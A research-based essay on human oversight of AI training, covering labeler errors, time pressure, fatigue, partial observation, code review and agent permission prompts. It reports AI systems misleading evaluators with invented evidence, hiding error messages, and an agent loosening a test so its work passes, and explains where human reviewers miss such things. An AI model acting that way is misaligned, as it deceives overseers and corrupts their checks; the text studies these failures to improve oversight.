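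Jia and colleagues prove that advantages avoid this problem. If the random model chooses each method half the time, its expected return at the start is 0.35. The advantages of the two steps add up to $(0.6-0.35)+(0.6-0.6)=0.25$ for the easy method and $(0.1-0.35)+(1-0.1)=0.65$ for the hard one. Each total is the final reward minus 0.35, so the better method gets the higher total.

In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to label the steps of a solution using only right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions. The model examined a solution, wrote out its thoughts, labelled every step and then judged whether the whole solution was right. It earned a reward only for the final verdict. Training on 3,200 labelled solutions raised the ProcessBench score of a model with 4 billion parameters from 60.3 to 85.2.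 ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step or recognise that there isn't one. A different model trained on the human step labels in PRM800K scored 56.5.

The outcome reward models of Uesato and colleagues had already learned to imitate step labels, but here the written thoughts were essential. When the researchers had another version of the model give labels without thinking first, training improved its step score by 0.7 points instead of 13.9. Fan and colleagues explain the effect with a lower bound on how much the thoughts $Z$ must reveal about the true step labels $Y$:

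$$I(Z;Y\mid X)\ \ge\ H(D\mid X)-H_b(P_e)-H(D\mid Y,X)$$

$X$ is what the model represents before it starts thinking, $D$ is whether the solution is right, and $P_e$ is how often the model's verdict is wrong. The terms are in bits. Suppose that, given $X$, the solution is equally likely to be right or wrong (1 bit of uncertainty), and that the model's verdict after thinking is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits). If the step labels fully determine whether the solution is right, the last term is zero and the thoughts must contain at least 0.53 bits about the steps. If 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the result remain when all the step labels are known, the minimum falls to 0.03 bits.

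The training can also fail in practice. As an older model got better at judging whole solutions, its ability to locate mistakes first rose and then fell, apparently because it had learned to judge solutions without locating their mistakes.

Step labels are also hard to apply to reasoning models, which often correct themselves. If a model writes "wait, 24 − 9 is 15" and continues correctly, Uesato and colleagues' rule still marks the later steps incorrect. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) instead treats each step as able to break sound reasoning or repair broken reasoning. The method uses a few step labels to show where the reasoning is sound and many outcome labels to constrain whether it is sound at the end.

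### When the mistake is a missing action

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ask in *FindTheFlaws* whether models that learn to judge steps in mathematics can also find errors in medicine, law or biology, where mistakes are less clear-cut. The same doubt applies to agents that use tools. For *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labelled each step of such agents' work and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.767, which implies that they would have agreed on about 53% of the steps by chance. Steps were more ambiguous in open-ended tasks such as web research and customer service.

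Fan and colleagues' method helped less on this benchmark. The 4-billion-parameter model that did well in mathematics improved from 43.7% to 49.1% at finding the first error. A larger model improved on average but got worse at one of the four kinds of task. The researchers attribute the weaker results to failures that don't appear as a wrong step, such as a missing action, too little evidence or a fruitless search.

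Suppose a customer asks an agent to cancel a subscription and refund the last payment. The agent finds the account, cancels the subscription and sends a polite confirmation, but never issues the refund. A labeler who checks whether each action was valid may approve all three, while a check of the customer's balance would show that the task had failed. Here the outcome check catches a mistake that step labels may miss, the reverse of what happened with the baker's rolls.

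Step labels can catch the missing refund if the instructions ask whether each action was the right one to take next. The labeler would then mark the confirmation wrong because the agent sent it too early. Labeling steps this way is closer to the overseer's approval in MONA. But the labeler has to know the whole task and remember what the agent hasn't yet done, which is harder than checking a line of arithmetic.

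## How time limits, missing context and fatigue change judgments

Labelers who have to keep a whole task in mind produce worse labels when they lack time, information or concentration. How much this harms training depends on whether their mistakes follow a pattern. If they do, the model can learn the wrong thing, whereas random mistakes mostly increase the number of labels needed for training.

### Errors that average out and errors that don't

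Suppose each label is +1 for good or −1 for bad, and a labeler flips a random fraction $e$ of them by accident. If the labels would average $m$ without mistakes, they now average

$$(1-e)\,m+e\,(-m)=(1-2e)\,m$$

The signal is now $1-2e$ times its original size. The random error in an average of $n$ labels is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$, so developers need about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels to be equally sure of the result. This approximation is most accurate when even careful people are split almost 50/50.

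With $e=0.1$, 80% of the signal remains and developers need about 1.6 times as many labels as they would with no mistakes. With $e=0.3$, only 40% remains and they need 6.25 times as many. Hurried labels with 30% mistakes are therefore better than careful labels with 10% mistakes only if each costs less than a quarter as much.

This arithmetic fails when many labelers make the same mistake. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, describe what happens if preferences depend on the labeler's state $s$, such as being rested or under stress. The reward model then learns from the average over all the states in the data:

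$$\bar p(y\succ y'\mid x)=\mathbb E_{s}\left[p_s(y\succ y'\mid x)\right]$$

Suppose rested people prefer an accurate answer to a flattering one 60% of the time, stressed people do so 30% of the time, and half of the labels come from each group. The average is 45%, so the reward model learns to score flattery higher, and more labels from the same mix would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. Checking whether labelers agree doesn't do much to detect the problem if they all work under the same conditions. The paper proposes this as a hypothesis and has no new data on people, so it doesn't show how large such shifts are.

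Some evaluator mistakes are harmful even if they are rare at first, because the model can learn to cause them. Suppose evaluators approve 10% of ordinary wrong answers but 80% of wrong answers with an invented quotation. If one wrong answer in 100 contains such a quotation, evaluators approve 10.7% of wrong answers overall, which looks tolerable. But training rewards invented quotations, so the model uses them more often. Once half of the wrong answers contain one, evaluators approve 45% of all wrong answers, although their judgment hasn't changed.

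### Three minutes to check an answer

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this effect with human evaluators. In a reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The evaluators judged answers from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

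| Task and source of the training reward | False positives | All wrong judgments | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, from judgments made without a time limit | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, from chatbot users' preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, from two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 points |

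The false positive rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. People approved more of the trained models' work, but it was hardly more often correct. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more often than chance ($e=0.585$). This makes the factor $1-2e$ negative, so labels like these would on average push the next round of training in the wrong direction.

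After training, the reading models' made-up evidence was more convincing and their arguments for wrong answers were more consistent. In the programming task, evaluators in a pilot study by Wen and colleagues wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. The trained model's faulty programs then often passed all three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, whereas the untrained model's typically failed the first. In one case, the evaluator wrongly accepted the trained model's program, although it passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

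The evaluators did not put less effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes for both models in the reading task, and in the programming task they spent 558 seconds on the trained model's work and 540 on the other model's. A model trained directly on correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed reward was responsible rather than RLHF itself.

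However, the study doesn't show how much of the problem came from hurry, because the researchers never varied the time limits. The final evaluators might have caught more mistakes with an hour per question. But the reward in the first row came from a model of evaluators who had no time limit, and it still produced a large increase in false positives. Giving people more time to label the training data may therefore not be enough if the reward model only roughly imitates their judgments.

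### Experiments that change the time available

The passages in the reading task came from a test whose questions people had answered both with and without a time limit. In *QuALITY*, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) recruited 45 people to answer multiple-choice questions about articles of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the timed version, people first read the question and its four possible answers, then had 40 seconds to skim or search the article and five more to answer. They were right 48.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. People from the same pool who read the whole article without a time limit chose the accepted answer 91.2% of the time.

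The difference of 43 percentage points overstates the effect of time on ordinary work, because the question writers earned a bonus when most of the hurried readers got a question wrong, and the untimed readers' own votes helped determine the accepted answer. Accuracy under the time limit also rose with practice, from 39.5% in the first round to 58.4% in the last, probably because people got better at searching.

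The untimed readers spent 50 to 60 minutes on each article and answered 20 questions about it, which is two and a half to three minutes per question. People in Wen and colleagues' study had about as long to judge an answer, which was not enough time to read the article it was about. Developers may get better labels for the same money if one person reads a long document or log properly and then judges many pieces of work based on it.

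Time pressure also changes how people use an AI's advice. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023), Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues asked people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by following a set of rules. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable one 20% and a wrong one 20%. In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 316 people to work with or without on-screen timers. The timers showed a recommended time of one minute per alien, but people could take longer.

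| When people saw the advice | Followed poor advice | Average score | Seconds per alien |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before answering | 41% → 59% | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 |
| After giving their own answer | 36% → 44% | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 |
| Never | – | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 |

The arrows show the change from no time pressure to time pressure. People who saw the advice first worked almost twice as fast under pressure, and their average score hardly fell because the advice was usually good. But they accepted poor advice much more often. A developer who checked only the average score would miss this increase, and a model can learn to exploit that kind of mistake. Answering before seeing the advice partly protected people from it, but added 14 seconds per alien under pressure.

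In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched the timers on and off every five minutes. They also found that people who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it was turned off. If reviewers learn the job during a rush, giving them more time later may not slow them down.

Having less time can increase or reduce people's reliance on an AI. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Cao and colleagues in which people gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could then change their mind. They usually relied on the AI less when they had less time for that last step. Hurried people may keep whichever answer they saw or worked out first. All of these participants were solving unfamiliar puzzles rather than grading an AI's work, so the effect may differ in size for experienced reviewers.

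### What evaluators can't see

Extra time does little to help an evaluator who lacks the necessary information. Someone standing next to a robot can hear its motor strain and see that the cup it is holding is cracked, but a log of its joint positions records neither. A programmer watching a coding agent can inspect the current files, which may have changed by the time a reviewer opens the log. But the log preserves output that scrolled past too quickly to read, work that ran in the background, and what happened while the observer was looking away.

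Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches an agent when evaluators see only part of what happened. If $G$ is the true return of a sequence of events $\vec s$, and the evaluator sees only the observations $\vec o$, then with enough comparisons RLHF trains the agent to maximise

$$G_{\text{obs}}(\vec s)=\mathbb E_{\vec s\,'\sim B(\cdot\mid\vec o)}\left[G(\vec s\,')\right]$$

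$B$ is the evaluator's belief about what may have happened, given what they saw. The agent therefore learns to do work that looks good to this evaluator, which may not be the best work.

In one of their examples, an agent has to install software, and the evaluator sees a log of the output. The agent can install it normally, skip it, or install it with a command that hides error messages. A log without any message about the software could mean that the agent skipped the installation, or that the installation failed and the agent hid the error.

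Suppose, using invented numbers, that the installation works half the time. A success scores 10 points, a failure with a visible error −4, a hidden failure −8 because it will cause trouble later, and skipping the installation 0. A trusting evaluator who finds no message thinks there is a 25% chance of a hidden failure, so they value the missing message at $0.25\times(-8)=-2$. A suspicious evaluator thinks the chance is 75% and values it at −6.

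| What the agent does | True average value | Value to the trusting evaluator | Value to the suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs normally | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −2 | −6 |

The trusting evaluator teaches the agent to hide errors, because seeing no error seems less bad than seeing a failure. With these numbers, this happens whenever the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure below 50%. In Lang and colleagues' simulations of their own version, the agent's behaviour switched exactly where their formula predicted.

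A person watching the terminal would have seen the agent type the command that hid the errors. A later reader could see it too if the log recorded commands as well as output, so developers can fix this problem without moving the review earlier.

Being more suspicious can cause a different problem. In another example, a successful installation normally leaves no message, but the agent can choose to produce a long, detailed log that nobody wants to read. Suppose the installation always works and is worth 10 points, and producing the long log subtracts 2. If an evaluator sees no message and thinks there is only a 70% chance that the agent did the work, the evaluator gives it 7 points. The long log earns 8, so the agent learns to produce it. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and they call the hidden errors deceptive inflation. They compare overjustification to a student who spends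 a whole weekly meeting proving how hard they worked, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

They assume that what the evaluator sees is fully determined by what happened. They prove that if RLHF then leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy must show at least one of these two faults compared with a truly optimal policy that doesn't maximise $G_{\text{obs}}$. The proof also assumes that evaluators compare attempts consistently according to their beliefs. Real people are less consistent, so the result describes a favourable case.

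Developers could try to correct for the missing information by including the evaluator's beliefs in the reward model. In four small simulations, this led to the best policy three times, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck. It failed in the fourth because the comparisons didn't contain enough information to identify what the evaluator wanted. The method also requires knowing what each evaluator believes. As alternatives, Lang and colleagues suggest combining many cheap judgments of partial records with a few expensive judgments of complete ones, and letting evaluators question the system about what they couldn't see.

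### Attention during a long watch

Live supervision of a competent agent consists mostly of waiting for something to go wrong. Psychologists have studied this kind of task since 1948, when Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like hand for occasional jumps of twice the usual length. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research that followed. Mackworth's participants missed more signals after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or eliminated the decline in detection, but urging them to pay special attention made no difference. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, and starts earlier in harder tasks.

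People might miss more signals because they find them harder to recognise, or because they become more reluctant to report doubtful ones. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by also counting false alarms. It measures sensitivity as

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

$H$ is the share of real signals that a person reports, $F$ is the share of harmless events they report, and $z$ converts each share to a position on the normal curve. Suppose a supervisor at first reports 84% of an agent's mistakes and objects to 16% of its correct actions, so $d'=z(H)-z(F)=1-(-1)=2$. An hour later, they report only 50% of the mistakes. If they now object to just 2% of correct actions, $d'$ is still about 2, and they have only become more reluctant to object. If they still object to 16%, $d'$ has fallen to 1, and they have become worse at telling mistakes from correct actions.

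Klein and Feltmate describe a meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995) of 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. Sensitivity fell in most of them, by an average of 0.71 standard deviations. Later researchers questioned this result. When people already raise almost no false alarms, that rate can't fall much further, so a growing reluctance to report a signal can look like a loss of sensitivity. People may also stop looking for a while, which produces a similar pattern. Klein and Feltmate accept these criticisms but think it would be wrong to conclude that sensitivity never declines. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, in *Advances in vigilance research* (September 2026), still described the decline as one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology and its cause as an open problem.

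Mistakes are harder to catch when they are rare. In an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), also in Klein and Feltmate's review, signals made up between 2% and 36% of events, and people reported a larger share of the signals when they were more common. As an agent improves, its supervisor may therefore catch a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. Developers could counter this by occasionally inserting known mistakes, which would also let them give the supervisor feedback.

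### Tired labelers and stable ones

Unlike someone keeping watch, a person labeling finished work has to answer every question and can usually stop for a break. The evidence that labelers get worse over time is mixed.

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their agreement, corrected for chance, fell from 0.92 in the first of seven main batches to 0.60 in the last. With five possible labels, this means two students agreed on about 94% of tweets at first and 68% at the end. Two of the three also gave longer runs of the same label in later batches, which may mean they had stopped thinking about each tweet.

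The time between the students' labels predicted agreement better than their speed did. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. The students sped up mainly at the start, while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most after their speed had levelled off, so speed didn't explain the decline. However, the later batches had longer gaps and also coincided with deadlines and tests at the university. With only three labelers, Abdulmumin and colleagues couldn't separate fatigue from shifting standards or pressure from other work. Students who labeled a tweet at the same moment may also have been sitting together, although the software hid their labels from one another.

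Other studies offer weaker evidence of fatigue. People who analysed political arguments for *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) said their work got noticeably worse after two hours. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) measured fatigue in people comparing language models' answers. Quality reportedly fell by 0.08 per hour when they just picked the better answer, 0.06 when they used a five-point scale and 0.03 when they used the paper's own format, which also lets people express hesitation. Each format had only five labelers, so individual differences could easily explain these results.

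*A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016) found almost no decline in a far larger dataset of about nine million pieces of work by online workers, who described images, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked other people's answers. The table shows the accuracy of workers who completed at least 100 tasks.

| Task | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
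|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking answers | 88.1% | 89.0% |

Some workers worked for the equivalent of weeks. The quality of a worker's first five tasks predicted the quality of their last 10% of tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points. In a follow-up experiment with 1,134 workers, a stricter standard for accepting work didn't make workers more careful, but those who fell below it tended to leave.

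These workers could stop whenever they liked, and each task took only three or four minutes. Hata and colleagues also compared the beginning and end of each person's time on the project, which could be months apart, so someone who got worse every evening and recovered overnight might look stable. Their results are good evidence against a gradual long-term decline among people who choose their own hours, but little evidence of how a reviewer performs in the fourth hour of a compulsory shift.

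The effects of practice can hide a labeler's fatigue or be mistaken for it. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that people sped up over about the first 25 tweets of a session, so a developer who compares early labels with late ones is partly comparing beginners with practised labelers. People who rate an agent live give fewer ratings as time goes on, but some of them may be satisfied with the agent rather than tired.

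Developers can limit the distortion from fatigue by showing each labeler the items in a different random order. Fatigue then affects all versions of a model about equally, and its effects are closer to random noise. If everyone judges the old model's answers in the morning and the new model's in the afternoon, fatigue could make the new model look better or worse than it is. Published papers often lack the details needed to check for such problems. *Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines Is More Cost-Effective Than Late-Stage Validation* (2026) surveyed 47 papers on label quality and found that only two stated at what stage the researchers had checked the labels.

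### What response time reveals

The time a person takes to choose can also be useful information. People tend to choose quickly when they strongly prefer one option and slowly when the options seem almost equal. Recording only which of two answers they chose leaves out this difference.

Psychologists often describe such decisions with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up with random fluctuations until it reaches a boundary. In the version used by *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), the evidence after time $\tau$ is

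$$S(\tau)=\Delta\,\tau+B(\tau)$$

$\Delta$ is how much better the person finds answer 1 than answer 0, and $B(\tau)$ is random noise. The person chooses answer 1 when $S$ reaches ½ and answer 0 when it reaches −½. The probability of choosing answer 1 and the average time $t$ are then

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}},\qquad \mathbb E[t]=\frac{\tanh(\Delta/2)}{2\Delta}$$

The formula for $P$ is the same one that Christiano and colleagues used for clips. The formula for time adds information when preferences are strong:

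| Strength of preference ($\Delta$) | Chooses answer 1 | Average time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.06 |

Choices alone hardly distinguish the last two rows. A developer would see one vote for answer 0 in about 55 comparisons with $\Delta=4$, and one in about 3,000 with $\Delta=8$. But the average time halves. If $c$ is +1 for answer 1 and −1 for answer 0, the two formulas combine into

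$$\Delta=\frac{\mathbb E[c]}{2\,\mathbb E[t]}$$

so developers can estimate the strength of a preference directly from average choices and average times. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) used this relationship to learn people's preferences faster, and response times added the most information when preferences were strong. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that a model can't always adapt to a new kind of labeler from their choices alone, but can do so from choices and response times together.

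The drift-diffusion model is an approximation, and other methods depend on it less. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) builds a training objective in which small errors in the estimated response times don't bias the learned reward. *ResponseRank* (2025) treats response times as a sign of preference strength without modeling their whole distribution.

Response times are easy to misread, because a slow answer may come from a long text, a slow reader or an interruption. The Setswana labelers went from about 20 seconds per tweet to under nine, but that doesn't mean their opinions had become stronger. Developers therefore need to compare times from the same person at a similar stage of the work. A tight limit can also make the times useless, as in Wen and colleagues' reading task, where people used the full three minutes whichever model they were judging. In live ratings, a long delay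 may mean that the person hesitated or that they are rating an earlier action.

A quick choice can also be wrong. In an experiment for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered difficult questions with help from a language model. When the model gave no explanation or sources, they agreed with 78.2% of its wrong answers and 67.2% of its correct ones. They were also more confident about the wrong answers and spent less time on them (0.89 minutes versus 1.05). The researchers had chosen questions that most people got wrong, so this pattern won't hold for questions in general. But a reward model that treated quick agreement as strong approval would have given these wrong answers extra reward. A model trained on that reward could then score higher by making its mistakes easier to accept quickly.

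## Reviewing code while it is written, before it is merged or afterwards

Programmers reviewed one another's code long before AI wrote any, and code written by AI agents now goes through much the same review. A person can judge an agent's code while the agent writes it, when the agent asks permission for a single action, when the finished change is waiting to be merged into the shared code, or after it has been merged. Programmers call a proposal to merge a set of changes a pull request. Companies that sell coding tools already train models on some of the responses people give at these stages.

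### Four chances to stop the billing agent

The billing agent from the earlier example weakened a test at step 4 so that any price within a euro of the correct one would pass. Reviewers at the four moments would have different chances to notice this and fix it.

| Moment | What the reviewer can see | What the reviewer can still change |
|---|---|---|
| While the agent writes | The edit as it happens, and what the agent tried before it | Everything that follows |
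| When the agent asks permission | One request, such as a change to a test file | Whether this action happens |
| Before merging | All the changed lines together, the test results and the agent's description | Whether the change joins the shared code, and in what form |
| After merging | How the program treats real customers | Only the future, by repairing or removing the change |

Watching an agent write code resembles pair programming, in which one person types while another follows along. The observer rarely has to ask why a line is there, because they saw the problem it was meant to solve. But watching takes up all of the observer's time, which defeats much of the purpose of having an agent.

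Answering a permission prompt takes seconds, but the request to edit the test would look the same if the test really were wrong. The reviewer of the pull request can judge the edit better, because the full set of changes shows that the agent loosened the test and didn't change the rounding code. But this reviewer can't undo anything the agent has already done outside the code, such as emailing customers.

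Some open-source projects let trusted developers merge a change before others review it. This keeps work moving, and reviewers can still have the change removed if they find a mistake. But because the merge doesn't wait for a review, everyone can easily assume that someone else has checked the change. If no one comments afterwards, the silence is therefore as ambiguous as when a trainer stops rating a robot.

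### What reviewers find in people's code

Programmers review code mainly to find defects, but most of their review comments are about other things. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) surveyed 873 programmers at Microsoft, and 44% named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing code. The researchers then sorted 570 review comments by subject. Only 14% concerned defects, while 29% suggested improvements unrelated to correctness, such as using clearer names or removing unused code. Most of the defects were small logic errors. Six comments dealt with high-level problems and five with security.

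The sample came only from discussions with at least two comments, so it excluded any comment that pointed out a bug the author then fixed without replying. The true share of defects may therefore be higher. But the interviews are consistent with the count. Several programmers complained that reviewers comment on formatting because it is easy and miss the real mistakes.

Bacchelli and Bird attribute this to reviewers often not understanding the change well enough. Programmers said finding defects required more understanding than any other purpose of review, and one senior developer called "understanding the reason of the change" the hardest part. Of those surveyed, 91% said unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, usually deeper and more detailed. Reviewers who were stuck often talked to the author in person.

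Anyone who reviews an agent's work only at the end is at a disadvantage, because when an agent has written the whole change, there may be no person who knows why each line is there. The reviewer can ask the agent, but the explanation comes from the system under review, and experiments by Wen and colleagues showed that training can make such explanations more convincing without making the work more correct.

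### File order and the size of a change

Review tools usually list the changed files in alphabetical order. *First Come First Served* (Fregnan, Braz and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this order affects what reviewers find. The researchers wrote a code change of five short files and put a different defect in the first and the last. One was a missed corner case, in which the code gave a discount only to customers above membership level 2 when those at level 2 should also have received it. The other was a missing "break" command, so the program ran on into the next case and charged too much for shipping to the UK. For about half of the 106 participants, the researchers renamed the files so that the two defects swapped places.

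| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Missed corner case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

Only the difference for the corner case was statistically significant. Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1, although most later said that a file's position had not affected whether they found the defects. Thirty of the 106 participants found neither defect, even though the change was roughly 250 lines long and they had no time limit.

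The same researchers looked at 219,476 pull requests in Java projects. Files listed earlier in a pull request received more comments than later ones, even after allowing for the number of changed lines and whether the file was a test. Only about 12% of the pull requests had review comments from a person. Reviewers may have read many of the others and found nothing to say, but a developer who uses "merged" as a training label can't tell those from the ones nobody read.

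In *Does Order Matter?*, Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026) asked whether this uneven attention leads to more bugs. For each file in 330,343 pull requests from 182 projects, they checked whether the next pull request to change it was a bug fix. It was for 56.7% of files in first position and 61.5% of files in thirtieth. The trend is real, but the correlation between position and later fixes is only 0.022, so file order explains almost none of the variation.

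The size of the change had a clearer effect on attention. The odds that a given file would receive a comment fell by 8.7% with each additional file, so the odds for each file in a change of 20 files are about a quarter of those in a change of five. Files that later needed a fix had 17% higher odds of receiving a comment, which suggests that reviewers noticed some of the risky files, though those files still needed a fix later.

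But the share of files with a later fix fell and then rose as pull requests grew. It was above 60% for pull requests with two or three files, 35% for those with ten, and 59% or more for those with over twenty. Rahman and colleagues suggest that very small changes give reviewers too little context. Another explanation may be that small changes are often patches to files that keep needing fixes, in which case a later fix is weak evidence about the review. Their measure can't distinguish between these explanations, because it counts a fix even if the bug was older than the change under review.

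Both studies describe reviewing habits that an agent could learn to benefit from, though neither study was about agents. An agent names its new files and decides how much to put in one pull request. If large changes get less scrutiny per file and developers reward merging, training could favour large changes without anyone intending it.

### Where the hourly limits come from

Guides to code review often advise reading no more than a few hundred lines an hour and stopping after about an hour. Much of this advice goes back to a study at Cisco Systems by Smart Bear Software, which sold a code review tool. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that 50 developers had used the tool to do 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code over ten months. Cohen described the results in his book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review*.

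Retellings tend to merge several limits into one. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* gives 200 lines as a good size for one review and 400 as the maximum, and separately advises reviewing fewer than 500 lines an hour. Conley's summary of the study quotes its finding that reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour found more defects than average, while above 450 lines an hour the result was below average in 87% of cases. Ganssle's review of the book puts the best speed at about 300 lines an hour or less and adds that reviewers became much less effective after about an hour.

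The study measured success as the number of defects found per line, which depends on reading speed by definition:

$$\frac{\text{defects}}{\text{line}}=\frac{\text{defects per hour}}{\text{lines per hour}}$$

Ganssle gives about 15 defects an hour as a typical yield. A reviewer who finds 15 an hour while reading 300 lines an hour finds 50 per thousand lines. If the same reviewer reads 600 lines an hour and still finds 15, that is only 25 per thousand. A team that wants one important file to be clean should care about defects found per thousand lines, while a team with more code than it can ever read may care more about defects found per hour.

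The causation may also run the other way, because a reviewer who finds many defects has to stop and describe each one, which slows the review. Nobody assigned the Cisco developers a reading speed, so the fast reviews may have been of simple code with few defects to find. The vendor's commercial interest is another reason for caution, although the general advice is close to older industry guidelines, some of which recommend about 200 lines an hour.

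The limits are hard to follow strictly with coding agents. Reading a 1,500-line change at 300 lines an hour takes five hours, or five separate sessions, and an agent may have written it in a few minutes. A reviewer who has to keep up will read faster, read only parts of the change, or rely on the tests.

### Approving one action at a time

Reviewers could avoid this backlog by checking an agent's actions as they come. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users by default to approve each action that might have side effects. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which argues for replacing most of these requests with an automated check, users approved 97% of them.

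A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, since careful users would also approve 97% of commands if only the other 3% were harmful. So Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a test environment. During each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

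The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop resembles the decline in attention during a long watch, but testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may have contained more people who never read the prompts, which could explain some of the drop. The testers also had none of their own code at risk. People protecting their company's database might refuse more often, though in the usage data they too had approved nearly everything.

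Approvals like these make poor training labels. Suppose a developer gives an action a reward of 1 if the user approves it and 0 otherwise. Combining Anthropic's two sets of figures gives an average reward of 0.97 for a typical action and 0.86 for a clearly dangerous one, though this is only a rough calculation because the figures come from different people. After 50 prompts, the average reward for the dangerous action is about 0.95. Training would then hardly distinguish between the two, and if the dangerous action helped to finish the task, any reward for finishing would easily outweigh the difference.

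Users responded very differently when Claude presented a plan for the whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. Not all of these plans were necessarily bad, since users may have changed their mind or wanted to see an alternative. But a plan explains the purpose of the work, which Bacchelli and Bird's reviewers had trouble finding out, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't written any code yet. A verdict on a plan can also carry more information, because an answer that is "yes" 61% of the time carries up to 0.96 bits, compared with 0.19 bits for one that is "yes" 97% of the time.

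People who tire of prompts also switch them off. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands through automatically. Most of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off altogether. Developers therefore can't tell how closely people supervise an agent by counting the prompts it is set up to show.

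### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users seem to replace approval with a different kind of supervision. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over the same range, interruptions became more common. New users stopped the agent in 5% of its turns and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between a person's message and the moment the agent stops, typically about 45 seconds.)

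Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. Users who approve every action have little reason to interrupt, because they can refuse the next request, but users who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. The higher rate of interruptions suggests that at least some experienced users are still watching, though it doesn't show how many mistakes they miss. The comparison is also between people who kept using the product and newcomers, many of whom will give it up, so the experienced users may have been more inclined to trust it from the start.

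For training, the reasons for interrupting matter as much as the number. Anthropic had Claude classify 500,000 interruptions:

| Reason for the interruption | Share |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The person had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The person wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
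| The person changed the requirements | 5% |

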